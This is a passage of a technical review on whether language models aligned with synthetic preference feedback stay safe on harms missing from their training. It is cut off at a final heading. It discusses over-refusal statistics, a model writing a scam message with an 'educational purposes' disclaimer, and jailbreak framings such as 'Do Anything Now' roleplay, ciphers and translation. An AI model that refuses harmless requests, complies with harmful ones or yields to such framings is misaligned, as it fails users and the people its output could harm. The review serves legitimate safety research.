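# Whether language models aligned with synthetic feedback stay safe on harms their training did not cover

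## What synthetic feedback is and what makes a harm unseen

Large language models learn to write by predicting the next word in a vast body of text. This does not teach a model to decline a request for help with a crime, so developers then train it on judgements about which answers are better. At first, people made these judgements by comparing answers. Today, rules and other language models make many of them. Judgements that do not come from human raters are called synthetic feedback.

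All synthetic feedback starts from a limited set of prompts. A model's training might include refusals of requests for threatening letters and stolen card numbers but nothing about faked medical studies. Whether the model will also refuse to fake a medical study is a question about generalisation, and it has no clear answer without a definition of "unseen" and a way to count failures.

### From base model to assistant

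Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, even when that text is an instruction. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) gave instructions to the original GPT-3, which usually produced irrelevant and repetitive text and failed to stop.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes most of that. Developers gather prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers, until it replies the way the examples do. If the examples include enough refusals, it will refuse too. Preference training also shows the model what to avoid, which SFT does not. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

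*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used the human version of this process. Crowdworkers talked to a model and chose between two answers at each step. On the helpfulness task they picked the better answer, while on the harmlessness task they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one. Models trained only on the helpfulness choices were far easier to provoke. A helpful-only model like this follows instructions but has had no training in refusal, which makes it a convenient starting point for experiments on safety training.

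The choices then train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the set of pairs $\mathcal{D}$. The reward model, with weights $\phi$, gives an answer the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the first answer is preferred. A difference of 1.5 points gives a probability of 82%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving far from the SFT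 model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. For any reward and any strength of penalty, there is a formula for the best possible assistant, and Rafailov and colleagues turned it around to express the reward through the assistant's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains, put into the reward-model loss, is the DPO loss:

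$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

For a prompt $x$, the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and a frozen copy, normally the SFT model, gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The difference between the logarithms of these probabilities, $\Delta(y)$, measures how far training has raised or lowered the answer's probability. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy, and $Z(x)$ scales the probabilities for each prompt so they add up to one.

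*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a large safety dataset, includes a pair of answers to a request for the most effective poisons. One answer starts to comply, and the other, which is safer, declines. The numbers below are invented, with $\beta = 0.1$ and natural logarithms.

| | Start of training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the refusal (chosen) | −20 | −15 |
| Log-probability of complying (rejected) | −18 | −28 |
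| Change from the frozen copy, chosen / rejected | 0 / 0 | +5 / −10 |
| Margin: $\beta$ × difference between the changes | 0 | 1.5 |
| $\sigma$(margin) | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.20 |

The model starts out about seven times more likely to comply than to refuse, and later becomes more than 400,000 times more likely to refuse. The pair's influence on the weight updates falls from 0.50 to 0.18, because DPO weights each pair by how wrongly the model still ranks its two answers. But the loss depends only on the margin between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. If the refusal's log-probability had changed by −2 and the compliant answer's by −17, the loss would be the same 0.20, even though the refusal would have become less likely than before.

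The loss falls whether the model learns to link refusal with the word "poison", with requests for dangerous things, or with any question that opens in a similar way, because nothing in the calculation refers to poison or harm. How the model responds to a harm that no training pair covered depends on which link it learned.

### Where the labels come from

Neither loss depends on who marked the chosen answer, so a machine can mark it. Using a rule of thumb to pick the answer takes the least work. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALMoST, a model trained on the assumption that a larger, better-prompted model usually gives the better answer. The idea is still in use. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of openly documented models, developers took chosen answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and rejected answers from one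 with 0.6 billion.

Synthetic feedback can also come from a model that criticises, revises or ranks answers using a set of written principles, called a constitution, as in constitutional AI. The model being trained can also supply its own examples. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) had the model answer each harmful prompt three times, then used a system instruction to force a fourth answer that refused. If the first three answers included both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal became the chosen answer and the unsafe one became the rejected answer.

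Developers also mix sources. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counts 125,000 pairs from the size rule in Olmo 3's preference data and 125,000 that a GPT model judged. The size rule does not take harm into account, while a constitution can describe it. None of these sources produces feedback on a request that is not in the training set.

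### How a few prompts become thousands

Prompts are costly to write by hand, so developers have a model generate more from a small set of examples. Wang and colleagues began with 175 hand-written tasks. In each round they showed GPT-3 eight examples, six from the human set and two from its own earlier output, and asked for new ones. A new instruction joined the pool only if its ROUGE-L score, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, was below 0.7 against every instruction already in it. This produced about 52,000 instructions. Kim and colleagues expanded ten hand-written queries to 10,000 in much the same way, with a stricter limit of 0.5.

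Suppose a team wants to generate harmful prompts and writes ten seeds, five about theft and five about harassment. One seed is "How do I steal from a shop at night". If the generator produces "How do I steal from a shop in the morning", the two share seven words in order and have a similarity score of 0.74, so either filter rejects the new prompt. "Which stores never check receipts" shares no words with the seed and passes, though it is still about theft. After thousands of rounds, the pool holds varied prompts about bicycle theft, parcel theft, cruel nicknames and threatening notes. Blackmail may well appear too, since it is close to both topics. No seed covers anything like malware, methods of self-harm or false polling dates. Prompts could drift to these topics, because some examples in each round come from the generator, but nothing directs it towards the missing ones.

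Ji and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing up guidelines and example prompts for each of 19 harm categories and having models generate prompts for every category separately, as part of a set of 44,600. This fills gaps within the list but does not extend coverage to harms outside it. Other projects inherit their coverage from earlier datasets. The SFT data for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 includes about 90,000 dedicated safety prompts, or 4% of the total, all taken from three such datasets.

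### Three senses of "unseen"

For common harms, "unseen" can only mean unseen in safety training, because pretraining text already contains fraud, threats, drug recipes and malicious code, and a base model can reproduce a good deal of it. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at successive training stages on harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them, compared with 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 3.9% for the finished instruction-following model. The 39.0% probably understates how much harmful material the base model had learned, because base models often fail to answer any request properly. The open question is whether a model's refusals extend to harms that its safety training did not cover.

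In the strictest sense, an unseen harm is a category that safety training did not cover. For example, a model whose safety training covers harassment might be tested on weapons. A category that researchers deliberately remove from the training data and keep for testing is called a held-out category. Categories can also be missing from training by accident. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a filter for harmful prompts whose test topics include three with no matching class in training: extremism, copyright infringement and military conflict.

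A known harm can also appear in a new form. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) rewrote each of 440 harmful requests in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, appeals to logic, a Caesar cipher and translation into Tamil. The rewriting kept the underlying harm the same but notably affected how often models refused. Wording or framing that gets a safety-trained model to answer a harmful request is called a jailbreak.

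A harm can also be unseen because the setting is new. A model that has learned to refuse in conversation may now use software tools to send email, move money or search files, and can do damage through these actions. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) distinguishes this agentic safety from content safety and jailbreak resistance, and warns against treating a result on one as a result on safety as a whole. For example, a reader who finds a Kiswahili test of fraud and data leakage by agents could wrongly conclude that it covers Kiswahili safety in general.

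### Why category lists disagree

Any claim about new categories of harm depends on the list that defines them, and no standard list exists. The one from MLCommons, an industry consortium, comes closest, but *SalamahBench* (2026) notes that many organisations still use their own. Xie and colleagues compared ten earlier datasets and found that some had one broad class for illegal activities while others separated theft from drug use, and several left out legal advice or political campaigning. Part of the disagreement reflects differences in law, since hate speech can be a crime in Germany but is often protected speech in the United States. The datasets also covered harms unevenly, with self-harm about a third as common as fraud. Xie and colleagues settled on 44 classes with ten requests in each.

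Benchmarks can rank models differently even on a harm category they both name. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) ranked 13 models by safety within each category and checked whether different benchmarks gave the same order. The benchmarks largely agreed on fraud, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, but much less on privacy, where it was 0.29. A model that does well on privacy in one benchmark may therefore do poorly on it in another.

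Overlap between harm categories causes a different problem. Ji and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between their labels for economic crime and white-collar crime, because many answers earned both. If researchers hold out white-collar crime and train on the rest, the training set still contains many examples of embezzlement and tax fraud labelled as economic crime. A good score on white-collar crime is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems that the model stays safe on a new kind of harm.

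The remedy is to sort prompts by content as well as by label. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on a single category, after removing prompts that also belonged to one particular other category. They removed prompts about weapons from the harassment set and prompts about misinformation from the set on illegal acts. This makes weapons a fair test for the harassment model, but it doesn't make every other category a fair test, since a request about illegal acts can easily involve cybercrime as well.

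### Counting harm and needless refusal

The basic measure is the harm rate, the share of harmful requests to which a model gives an answer judged harmful. With $n$ requests,

$$\text{harm rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i, y_i)$$

where $h$ is 1 if answer $y_i$ gives real help with harmful request $x_i$, and 0 otherwise. Xie and colleagues apply this by substance. An answer that opens with an apology and then supplies the instructions counts as harmful, and one that opens with "Sure" and supplies nothing does not.

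A judge model usually assigns the value of $h$, because there are too many answers for people to read. It is a language model that labels answers as harmful, safe or refusing. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran identical answers through the scoring systems of five benchmarks. On one set of prompts, the benchmark's own scorer labeled 97% of answers unsafe, while the strictest of the others labeled 12% unsafe. Across the study, changing the scorer affected results more than changing the prompts, though they treat that comparison as suggestive because it covers only 13 models. Harm rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and the most reliable evidence comes from models tested on the same prompts and scored by the same judge.

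Using the same judge model throughout does not remove every distortion. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judge models are better at spotting violence than bad financial advice, so a measured difference between two harm categories may partly reflect the judge's accuracy. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges also become less reliable when the attack or the tested model changes. Safety training changes how a model writes, so it may also affect how reliably the judge scores it.

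A model that refuses everything has a harm rate of zero, even on held-out categories, so evaluations also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation between harm rate and over-refusal (r = −0.03). Over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and the model with the highest rate still complied with 11.70% of harmful requests. A fall in harm rate on an untrained category is therefore good evidence of wider safety only if the model still answers harmless questions that resemble the harmful ones in that category.

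## Preferences ranked by model size or general quality

A developer can build preference pairs without deciding what counts as harm. One method assumes that larger models write better answers, so it prefers the larger model's answer to the smaller one's. Another has a strong model score answers for general quality. Both methods rank answers to harmful requests, such as a request for a scam message, the same way they rank answers to harmless ones, so training on the pairs improves safety only if the preferred answers also happen to be safer.

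### How ALMoST turned model size into feedback

The training of ALMoST, the 2023 model that introduced the size rule, shows where a safety signal could enter or get lost, though the model is now mainly of historical interest. Kim and colleagues had LLaMA-30B, a base model with 30 billion parameters, expand their ten handwritten queries to 10,000. Each generation prompt held ten examples, seven fixed and three taken from earlier output. A filter removed queries with words such as "picture" or "video", but no step checked whether the queries covered any harms, or which ones.

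Five versions of LLaMA then answered each query. They differed in size and in the sample conversations placed before the query. From best to worst, the assumed ranking was:

1. 30 billion parameters, with three long and thorough conversations written for the project
2. 30 billion, with five conversations from an older set meant to show a helpful, harmless and honest assistant
3. 13 billion, with three conversations from the older set
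4. 7 billion, with three
5. 7 billion, with one

Five ranked answers give up to ten preference pairs per query. Many of these pairs were wrong because a large model sometimes writes a bad answer, so Kim and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter removed answers with phrases such as "I don't know". It also kept a pair only if the chosen answer was longer than the rejected one, or longer than $M - S/2$, where $M$ and $S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the answers' lengths. The second filter was a reward model trained on about 20,000 pairs of answers from the question site Stack Exchange. They kept a pair only if this model ranked its answers in the same order as the size rule, which left 13,687 pairs.

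The length filter made sense for ordinary questions, where a very short answer often means that generation failed, but refusals are often short too. Suppose, as an invented example, that five answers to a harmful query have 900, 60, 400, 300 and 200 characters, in rank order, and the 60-character answer is a refusal. The threshold $M - S/2$ is about 230. The three pairs that prefer the refusal all fail, because it is shorter than both the rejected answer and the threshold. The pair that prefers the 900-character answer to the refusal passes. If the long answer complied with the request, the only surviving pair that includes the refusal teaches the model not to refuse. Kim and colleagues do not count such cases, but the rule clearly favours long answers over brief refusals.

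A reward model with 7 billion parameters was trained on the surviving pairs. LLaMA-30B, using the best prompt, then wrote four candidate answers at each step of a simulated conversation, and the reward model picked one. LLaMA-7B was trained on about 20,000 of these conversations with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then with reinforcement learning against the same reward model, to produce the final ALMoST.

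Size was the weaker part of the rule. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each LLaMA version with Alpaca-7B, an open model trained on outputs from OpenAI's InstructGPT. LLaMA-30B with five of the older conversations won 39 of 160 comparisons, while LLaMA-7B with the three thorough conversations won 52. The thorough conversations cover topics such as how to cook spaghetti. Much of what the reward model learned to prefer was probably their full, well-organised style.

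### What its harmlessness score measured

Kim and colleagues tested ALMoST on 221 multiple-choice items, some of which concern harmlessness. The published percentages are consistent with 58 harmlessness items, and the counts below assume that number.

| Model | Harmless score | Correct out of 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 53.4% | 31 |
| ALMoST after SFT | 56.9% | 33 |
| ALMoST, final | 60.3% | 35 |
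| ALMoST's reward model | 67.2% | 39 |
| Vicuna-7B | 72.4% | 42 |

Random guessing would get about 29 questions right. The final model beat Alpaca by four questions, but with so few questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about six percentage points. Vicuna, which did best, was trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. ChatGPT already had safety training, so Vicuna may have learned to imitate some of its refusals.

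Even a perfect score would not show that a model refuses harmful requests. Each item presents a question with two finished answers, and the model has to pick the more helpful, harmless and honest one. The evaluators wrote the start of the model's reply and checked whether "A" or "B" was the more probable next word. Because the model never had to answer the question itself, it could recognise the safer answer and still comply when a user made the request directly. The test also can't show how a model handles unseen harms, because nobody checked whether its items overlap with the 10,000 training queries. It doesn't measure needless refusals either.

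### General quality scores and the case of Zephyr

Later in 2023, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues replaced the size rule with GPT-4's scores in *Zephyr*. They fine-tuned the open model Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations and then applied DPO to pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four model answers each. GPT-4 had rated the answers on criteria such as instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness. In each pair, the chosen answer was the one with the highest average score, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the other three.

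Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, against 6.86 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, which was trained with far more human feedback. But Tunstall and colleagues state that they did not consider safety. In one of their examples, the prompt requests a scam text message. Before DPO, the model wrote a fake prize notice with a request for bank details. After DPO on general-quality feedback, it wrote a more polished scam and added a note that the message was for educational purposes.

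In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. They also trained a safer counterpart to Zephyr from the same Mistral base. During training, an automated attack repeatedly searched for text that made the model start to comply, and the model learned to refuse. The new model resisted every attack better than ordinary Zephyr. The training attack succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The gains were smaller for attacks that worked differently from the one used in training.

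So the base model could learn to refuse when its training included harmful requests and marked refusal as the goal. The comparison does not isolate the effect of those examples, because the safer model trained on Zephyr's conversations but not on its preference pairs. Still, the result fits with a more direct measurement of what models learn from UltraFeedback.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained an ordinary reward model and a DPO model on the same preference pairs. The DPO model's implicit reward is how much training raised an answer's log-probability. After training on tens of thousands of judgements about quality from UltraFeedback, the implicit reward ranked the safer answer higher in 50.5% of safety pairs from the benchmark RewardBench, and the ordinary reward model did so in 52.4%. Guessing would give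 50%.

Human labels alone do not solve this. Scorers trained on human votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models, preferred the right answer in only 33.3% and 37.7% of the same safety pairs. Those trained on HH-RLHF, the human comparisons from Bai and colleagues' project, did so in 68.2% and 74.1%. These results come from one small model, Gemma-2B, but they suggest that the content of the judgements matters more than whether a person or a machine made them.

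### How DPO ranks answers to unfamiliar prompts

Lin and colleagues mainly tested whether DPO generalises as well as a separate reward model. On new examples from the training dataset, the two did about equally well, with the reward model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the reward model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments, and DPO's implicit reward was less accurate by 3 points on average and by up to 7.

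One of their experiments used a recipe similar to Zephyr's, training a supervised Mistral 7B model from the Zephyr team on UltraFeedback. On familiar data, the implicit reward was 81.7% accurate and the reward model 81.6%. On five other datasets, accuracy fell to 66.4% for the implicit reward and 69.2% for the reward model. These drops of about 15 and 12 points were far larger than the gap between the methods.

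This gives DPO a modest disadvantage on unseen harms, though the evidence is indirect. The experiments measured how well a model ranks two given answers, and the unfamiliar data was chat, web questions and summaries. Switching from DPO to a separate reward model might add a few points of accuracy on new prompts. A team would still need data that distinguishes safe answers from harmful ones, because both methods were close to chance on safety after training on UltraFeedback.

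### When the larger model gives the safer answer

The size rule can teach refusal only under a specific condition. Suppose the larger model refuses a harmful prompt with probability $p_L$ and the smaller one with probability $p_S$, independently of each other. A pair teaches refusal when the larger model refuses and the smaller one complies. It teaches compliance in the opposite case. The difference between the two probabilities is

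$$p_L(1-p_S) - p_S(1-p_L) = p_L - p_S$$

If both models refuse a prompt, or both comply, the pair may train style but not whether to refuse. Preferring the larger model's response therefore provides a safety signal only to the extent that the larger model refuses harmful prompts in the training set more often than the smaller one, and it provides none if the set has no harmful prompts.

There is little reason to expect larger models to refuse more harmful requests. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in six families and found no correlation between size and resistance to attack within families. Resistance varied widely between families, which they attribute to training data and methods. They counted an attempt at the harmful task even if the result was poor, so small models did not score as more resistant just because they did difficult tasks badly. The exception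 was copyright, where the largest models reproduced more protected text.

The larger model is sometimes clearly worse. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested two sizes of Qwen 2.5 on "Do Anything Now" prompts, jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. The 3-billion-parameter model resisted 49.0% of them and the 1.5-billion-parameter model 77.7%. If these are treated as refusal rates, pairs that prefer the larger model's response to such prompts would teach refusal 11% of the time and compliance 40%.

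### Delta learning and its safety results

Geng and colleagues gave the size rule a new justification. They argue that preference training relies on the difference, or delta, between two answers, so even two weak answers can improve a stronger model. In a small experiment, they used a Llama model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Supervised training on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two taught the model to use more headings. The average rose to 81.1, and the model began to turn nearly every word into a heading.

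Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to a full training recipe, starting from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had completed the supervised stage of Tülu 3 training. The original Tülu 3 recipe collects answers from many strong models and has GPT-4o score them. They kept the prompts but took the chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The average over 11 capability benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 for the original preference data. When GPT-4o judged the same pairs, it preferred the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time.

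Safety moved in the opposite direction. The table gives average scores for refusing harmful requests and for resisting jailbreaks, where higher is safer. The last column shows how much better the model that generated the chosen answers resisted jailbreaks than the model that generated the rejected ones.

| Preference data | Refusal | Jailbreak resistance | Gap between source models |
|---|---|---|---|
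| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | 96.2 | 90.1 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 | +4.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 | +6.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 95.6 | 79.1 | – |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 | −13.5 |

The starting model already refused nearly all plain harmful requests, and training on any version of the preference data changed that rate by less than a point. Jailbreak resistance fell in every case, and it fell most for the pair with the best capability results. Tests using only plain requests would have missed this decline.

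Geng and colleagues suggest that the delta between Qwen 3B and Qwen 1.5B pointed in the wrong direction, since the 3B model is easier to jailbreak. The Llama pair does not fit this explanation. Llama 3B resisted 95.0% of "Do Anything Now" prompts, compared with 87.0% for Llama 1B and 87.7% for the starting model. Yet training on the Llama pair lowered the starting model's resistance to 73.0%.

Their other suggestion, which concerns the prompts, could explain more of the results. All the versions used the Tülu 3 prompts, and preference pairs can reflect a safety difference between two models only if the prompts reveal it. For example, a model's answers to algebra questions can't provide training in resisting jailbreaks, however well that model resists them. This would also explain why GPT-4o's judgements of much stronger answers did not prevent the decline. Geng and colleagues did not test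 the suggestion by adding jailbreak prompts, so it remains a conjecture.

Their mathematical result points to a further difficulty. It concerns logistic regression, a simple classifier whose weights form a vector. Accuracy depends on the angle between a model's weights and the ideal weights. Let $\alpha_0$ be the cosine of that angle for the model in training, and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ the cosines for the teachers that supply chosen and rejected labels. With enough dimensions and a suitable length of training, the model very probably improves if

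$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 N > 0$$

where $N$ measures how far the difference between the teachers reinforces the errors the model already makes. In high dimensions $N$ is usually small, which is why two weak teachers can help a strong student.

The proof doesn't address safety, but it can be extended to it by letting the ideal weights stand for perfectly safe behaviour. Higher general quality then no longer guarantees that $\alpha_c$ is larger than $\alpha_r$. The factor $1-\alpha_0^2$ also shrinks as the student improves, from 0.75 at $\alpha_0 = 0.5$ to about 0.10 at $\alpha_0 = 0.95$. A model that is already quite safe therefore has little to gain from such pairs, while the noise term keeps almost its full effect.

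### Chosen answers from stronger models

The Tülu prompts served general training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used prompts about harm. They started with six base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and gave each one supervised training on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 safety examples. They then ran DPO on 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset with 19 harm categories, and varied only the source of the answers and labels.

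To measure harm, they gave each model 100 requests from AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The averages below are across the six models.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average harm rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer from the dataset | Model's own | 56.5% | 31–69% |
| Larger open model | Model's own | 54.8% | 33–69% |
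| GPT-4o | Model's own | 53.8% | 30–66% |
| Best from six small models | Worst from the same six | 28.3% | 3–45% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | Original human-labelled pairs | 25.7% | 4–41% |
| Best from eleven models, large and small | Worst from the same eleven | 22.2% | 4–39% |
| Best of the model's own answers | Worst of its own answers | 14.3% | 1–29% |

The model's own answers gave the lowest harm rate for all six models, but the methods differed by only a point or two on general benchmarks. A team that chose its preference data by general performance would have seen almost no sign of the difference in harm rates.

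Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs, but their table also suggests that judging the answers mattered more than excluding other models. The three worst rows labeled answers by their source, while the rows for "best" and "worst" answers used a reward model. When answers from GPT-4o and the larger models won automatically, the harm rate was about 54%. It fell to 22.2% when the reward model chose from a pool that included those models, and by another 8 points when the pool was restricted to the model's own answers. The mixed pool also contained small models, so this is not a clean comparison.

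They attribute this to the models learning superficial cues. When every chosen answer comes from GPT-4o and every rejected one from the model in training, a model can distinguish them by style rather than harmfulness. The DPO loss on these pairs dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones nearly perfectly. When both answers came from the model itself, the loss fell slowly and the classifier often confused the two. Across all the datasets, harm rates were lowest when the classifier was moderately accurate. When it could hardly separate the answers, the pairs probably contained too little information about safety.

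Nobody has identified the cue. Wang and colleagues tried three corrections on the pairs with human-preferred answers, which had given a harm rate of 51% in one model. The rate was 49% when they matched the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers, 60% when they removed stray formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs with equal relevance scores. Easy separation is correlated with harm, but something simpler may contribute to the link. The models had already had safety training, so some of their own answers were probably refusals, and a rule that always rejects the model's own answer would mark those refusals as bad. The results table omits the models before DPO, so it is unclear whether the worst pairs damaged existing safety or just failed to add any.

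These harm rates also do not measure whether safety extends to harms the training did not cover. AdvBench consists of requests for things like malicious code, which the safety training covered. Wang and colleagues call it a jailbreak test, but the example they print is a plain request. Labels based only on the answer's source did not reliably teach refusal even for harms in the training prompts, so it is hard to see how they could teach it for other harms.

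Current recipes still rank responses by model size because this improves capability with little effort, while other data supplies the safety. The instruction-following version of Olmo 3 is an example. In tests by Latif and colleagues, almost all of the fall in its harm rate came during supervised fine-tuning, before it was trained on any preference pairs. The rate rose slightly afterwards, but the cause is unclear because the later stages mixed pairs ranked by size with other feedback.

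## Feedback from written principles

Labels based on model size or general quality contain little information about harm, but a written principle can provide that information. In constitutional AI, the principle can be as simple as "Choose the less harmful response". Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* and used it to train an assistant without human labels for harm.

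An instruction that general applies to every kind of harm, but whether it solves the problem of unseen harms depends on which models in the process receive it, and with which prompts.

### From a harmful prompt to a revised answer

The process starts with a helpful-only model, which had 52 billion parameters in the main experiments. Bai and colleagues gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. For example, it gave shoplifting tips when prompted for ways to steal from a grocery store without getting caught.

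The researchers then asked the model to criticise its answer under one of 16 principles, picked at random. Many principles described harm in general terms, while others targeted specific problems, such as gender bias or criminal advice. The model wrote that its answer gave practical help with a crime. When asked to rewrite the answer, it advised against theft and suggested food banks and assistance programmes.

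The model went through this cycle four times for each prompt. Its second critique of the grocery answer described the new version as perfect, and its third called for stronger condemnation. The fourth said that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, presumably because the randomly drawn principle was the one about suitability for children. The final revision doesn't mention the law and says that stealing is wrong and can hurt people.

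Most of the improvement came from the first revision. The critiques were often inaccurate, and large models did almost as well when they rewrote their answers without a critique.

Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a base model on the prompts and revised answers, without the principles and critiques. They also included ordinary answers to 135,296 harmless prompts to keep the model useful.

### From two answers to a reward

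In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. For the grocery question, answer A might decline and mention food banks, while answer B declines but adds that the store is easiest to rob when it is busy. A separate feedback model is given the question, both answers and a principle from a second set of 16, and has to pick A or B. If it gives A a log-probability of −0.5 and B −1.9, the probabilities, scaled to add up to one, are 80% for A and 20% for B. These probabilities become the label.

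A preference model, which is another name for a reward model, learns from these labels. If $p$ is the label for A and $d$ is the score of A minus the score of B, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p\,\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-d)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = p$, where $d$ is the gap between the two scores and $p$ is the label. A label of 80% therefore pulls the gap towards 1.4, while a label of 100% would push it up without limit. Bai and colleagues got much better results from graded labels than from all-or-nothing ones. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, so they restricted them to between 40% and 60%, which keeps the target gap below about 0.41. Without that restriction, the assistant learned to give more extreme answers.

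The preference model was trained on 182,831 of these comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the assistant to score well under the preference model.

Crowdworkers judged the constitutional model more harmless than an assistant trained on human harm labels. They were instructed to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, which favoured the constitutional model because it almost never evaded a question. After too much training, though, the model became harsh with users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

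### Where the prompts came from

Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts while trying to provoke earlier models, a practice known as red-teaming. A base model that had seen examples generated another 140,335, and the reinforcement learning stage added 491,142 more. In total, a model wrote 94% of the about 674,000 red-team prompts. The set probably covers the topics that occurred to the crowdworkers much better than any others.

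Both tests resembled the training data. One used 64 hand-picked red-team prompts that were absent from training but covered no new categories of harm. The other used conversations written by crowdworkers, which Bai and colleagues describe as similar in distribution to the training data. Neither test can show whether the assistant stays safe on a harm missing from its 674,000 training prompts.

### The case for principles and the reply

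The case for principles is that they can cover harms that are missing from the seed prompts. A feedback model asked to choose the less harmful answer can apply that instruction to a faked medical study as easily as to shoplifting, because it learned about both in pretraining. Bai and colleagues found some evidence for this when they tested models on 438 pairs of answers that differed in helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness, 217 of them mainly about subtle harms. Large models that reasoned step by step came close to the accuracy of a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human judgements.

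The reply is that the assistant only ever practises on the prompts it receives. Leaving out the penalty for moving too far from the starting model, reinforcement learning maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]$$

The preference model $r_\phi$ can score an answer to any prompt, but training averages its scores only over the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$. If none of them requests a faked study, training never rewards the assistant for refusing to write one. The assistant is also never shown the constitution, whereas later methods such as deliberative alignment teach a model the text of its rules. It has to learn the general rule from examples, as it would with human labels.

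Both points can be true because they concern different models. The feedback model receives the principle itself and can apply it widely, while the assistant learns only from the principle's consequences on particular prompts. The preference model comes between the two in training, and it is the easiest place to test how far a principle's influence extends.

### What a single general principle achieved

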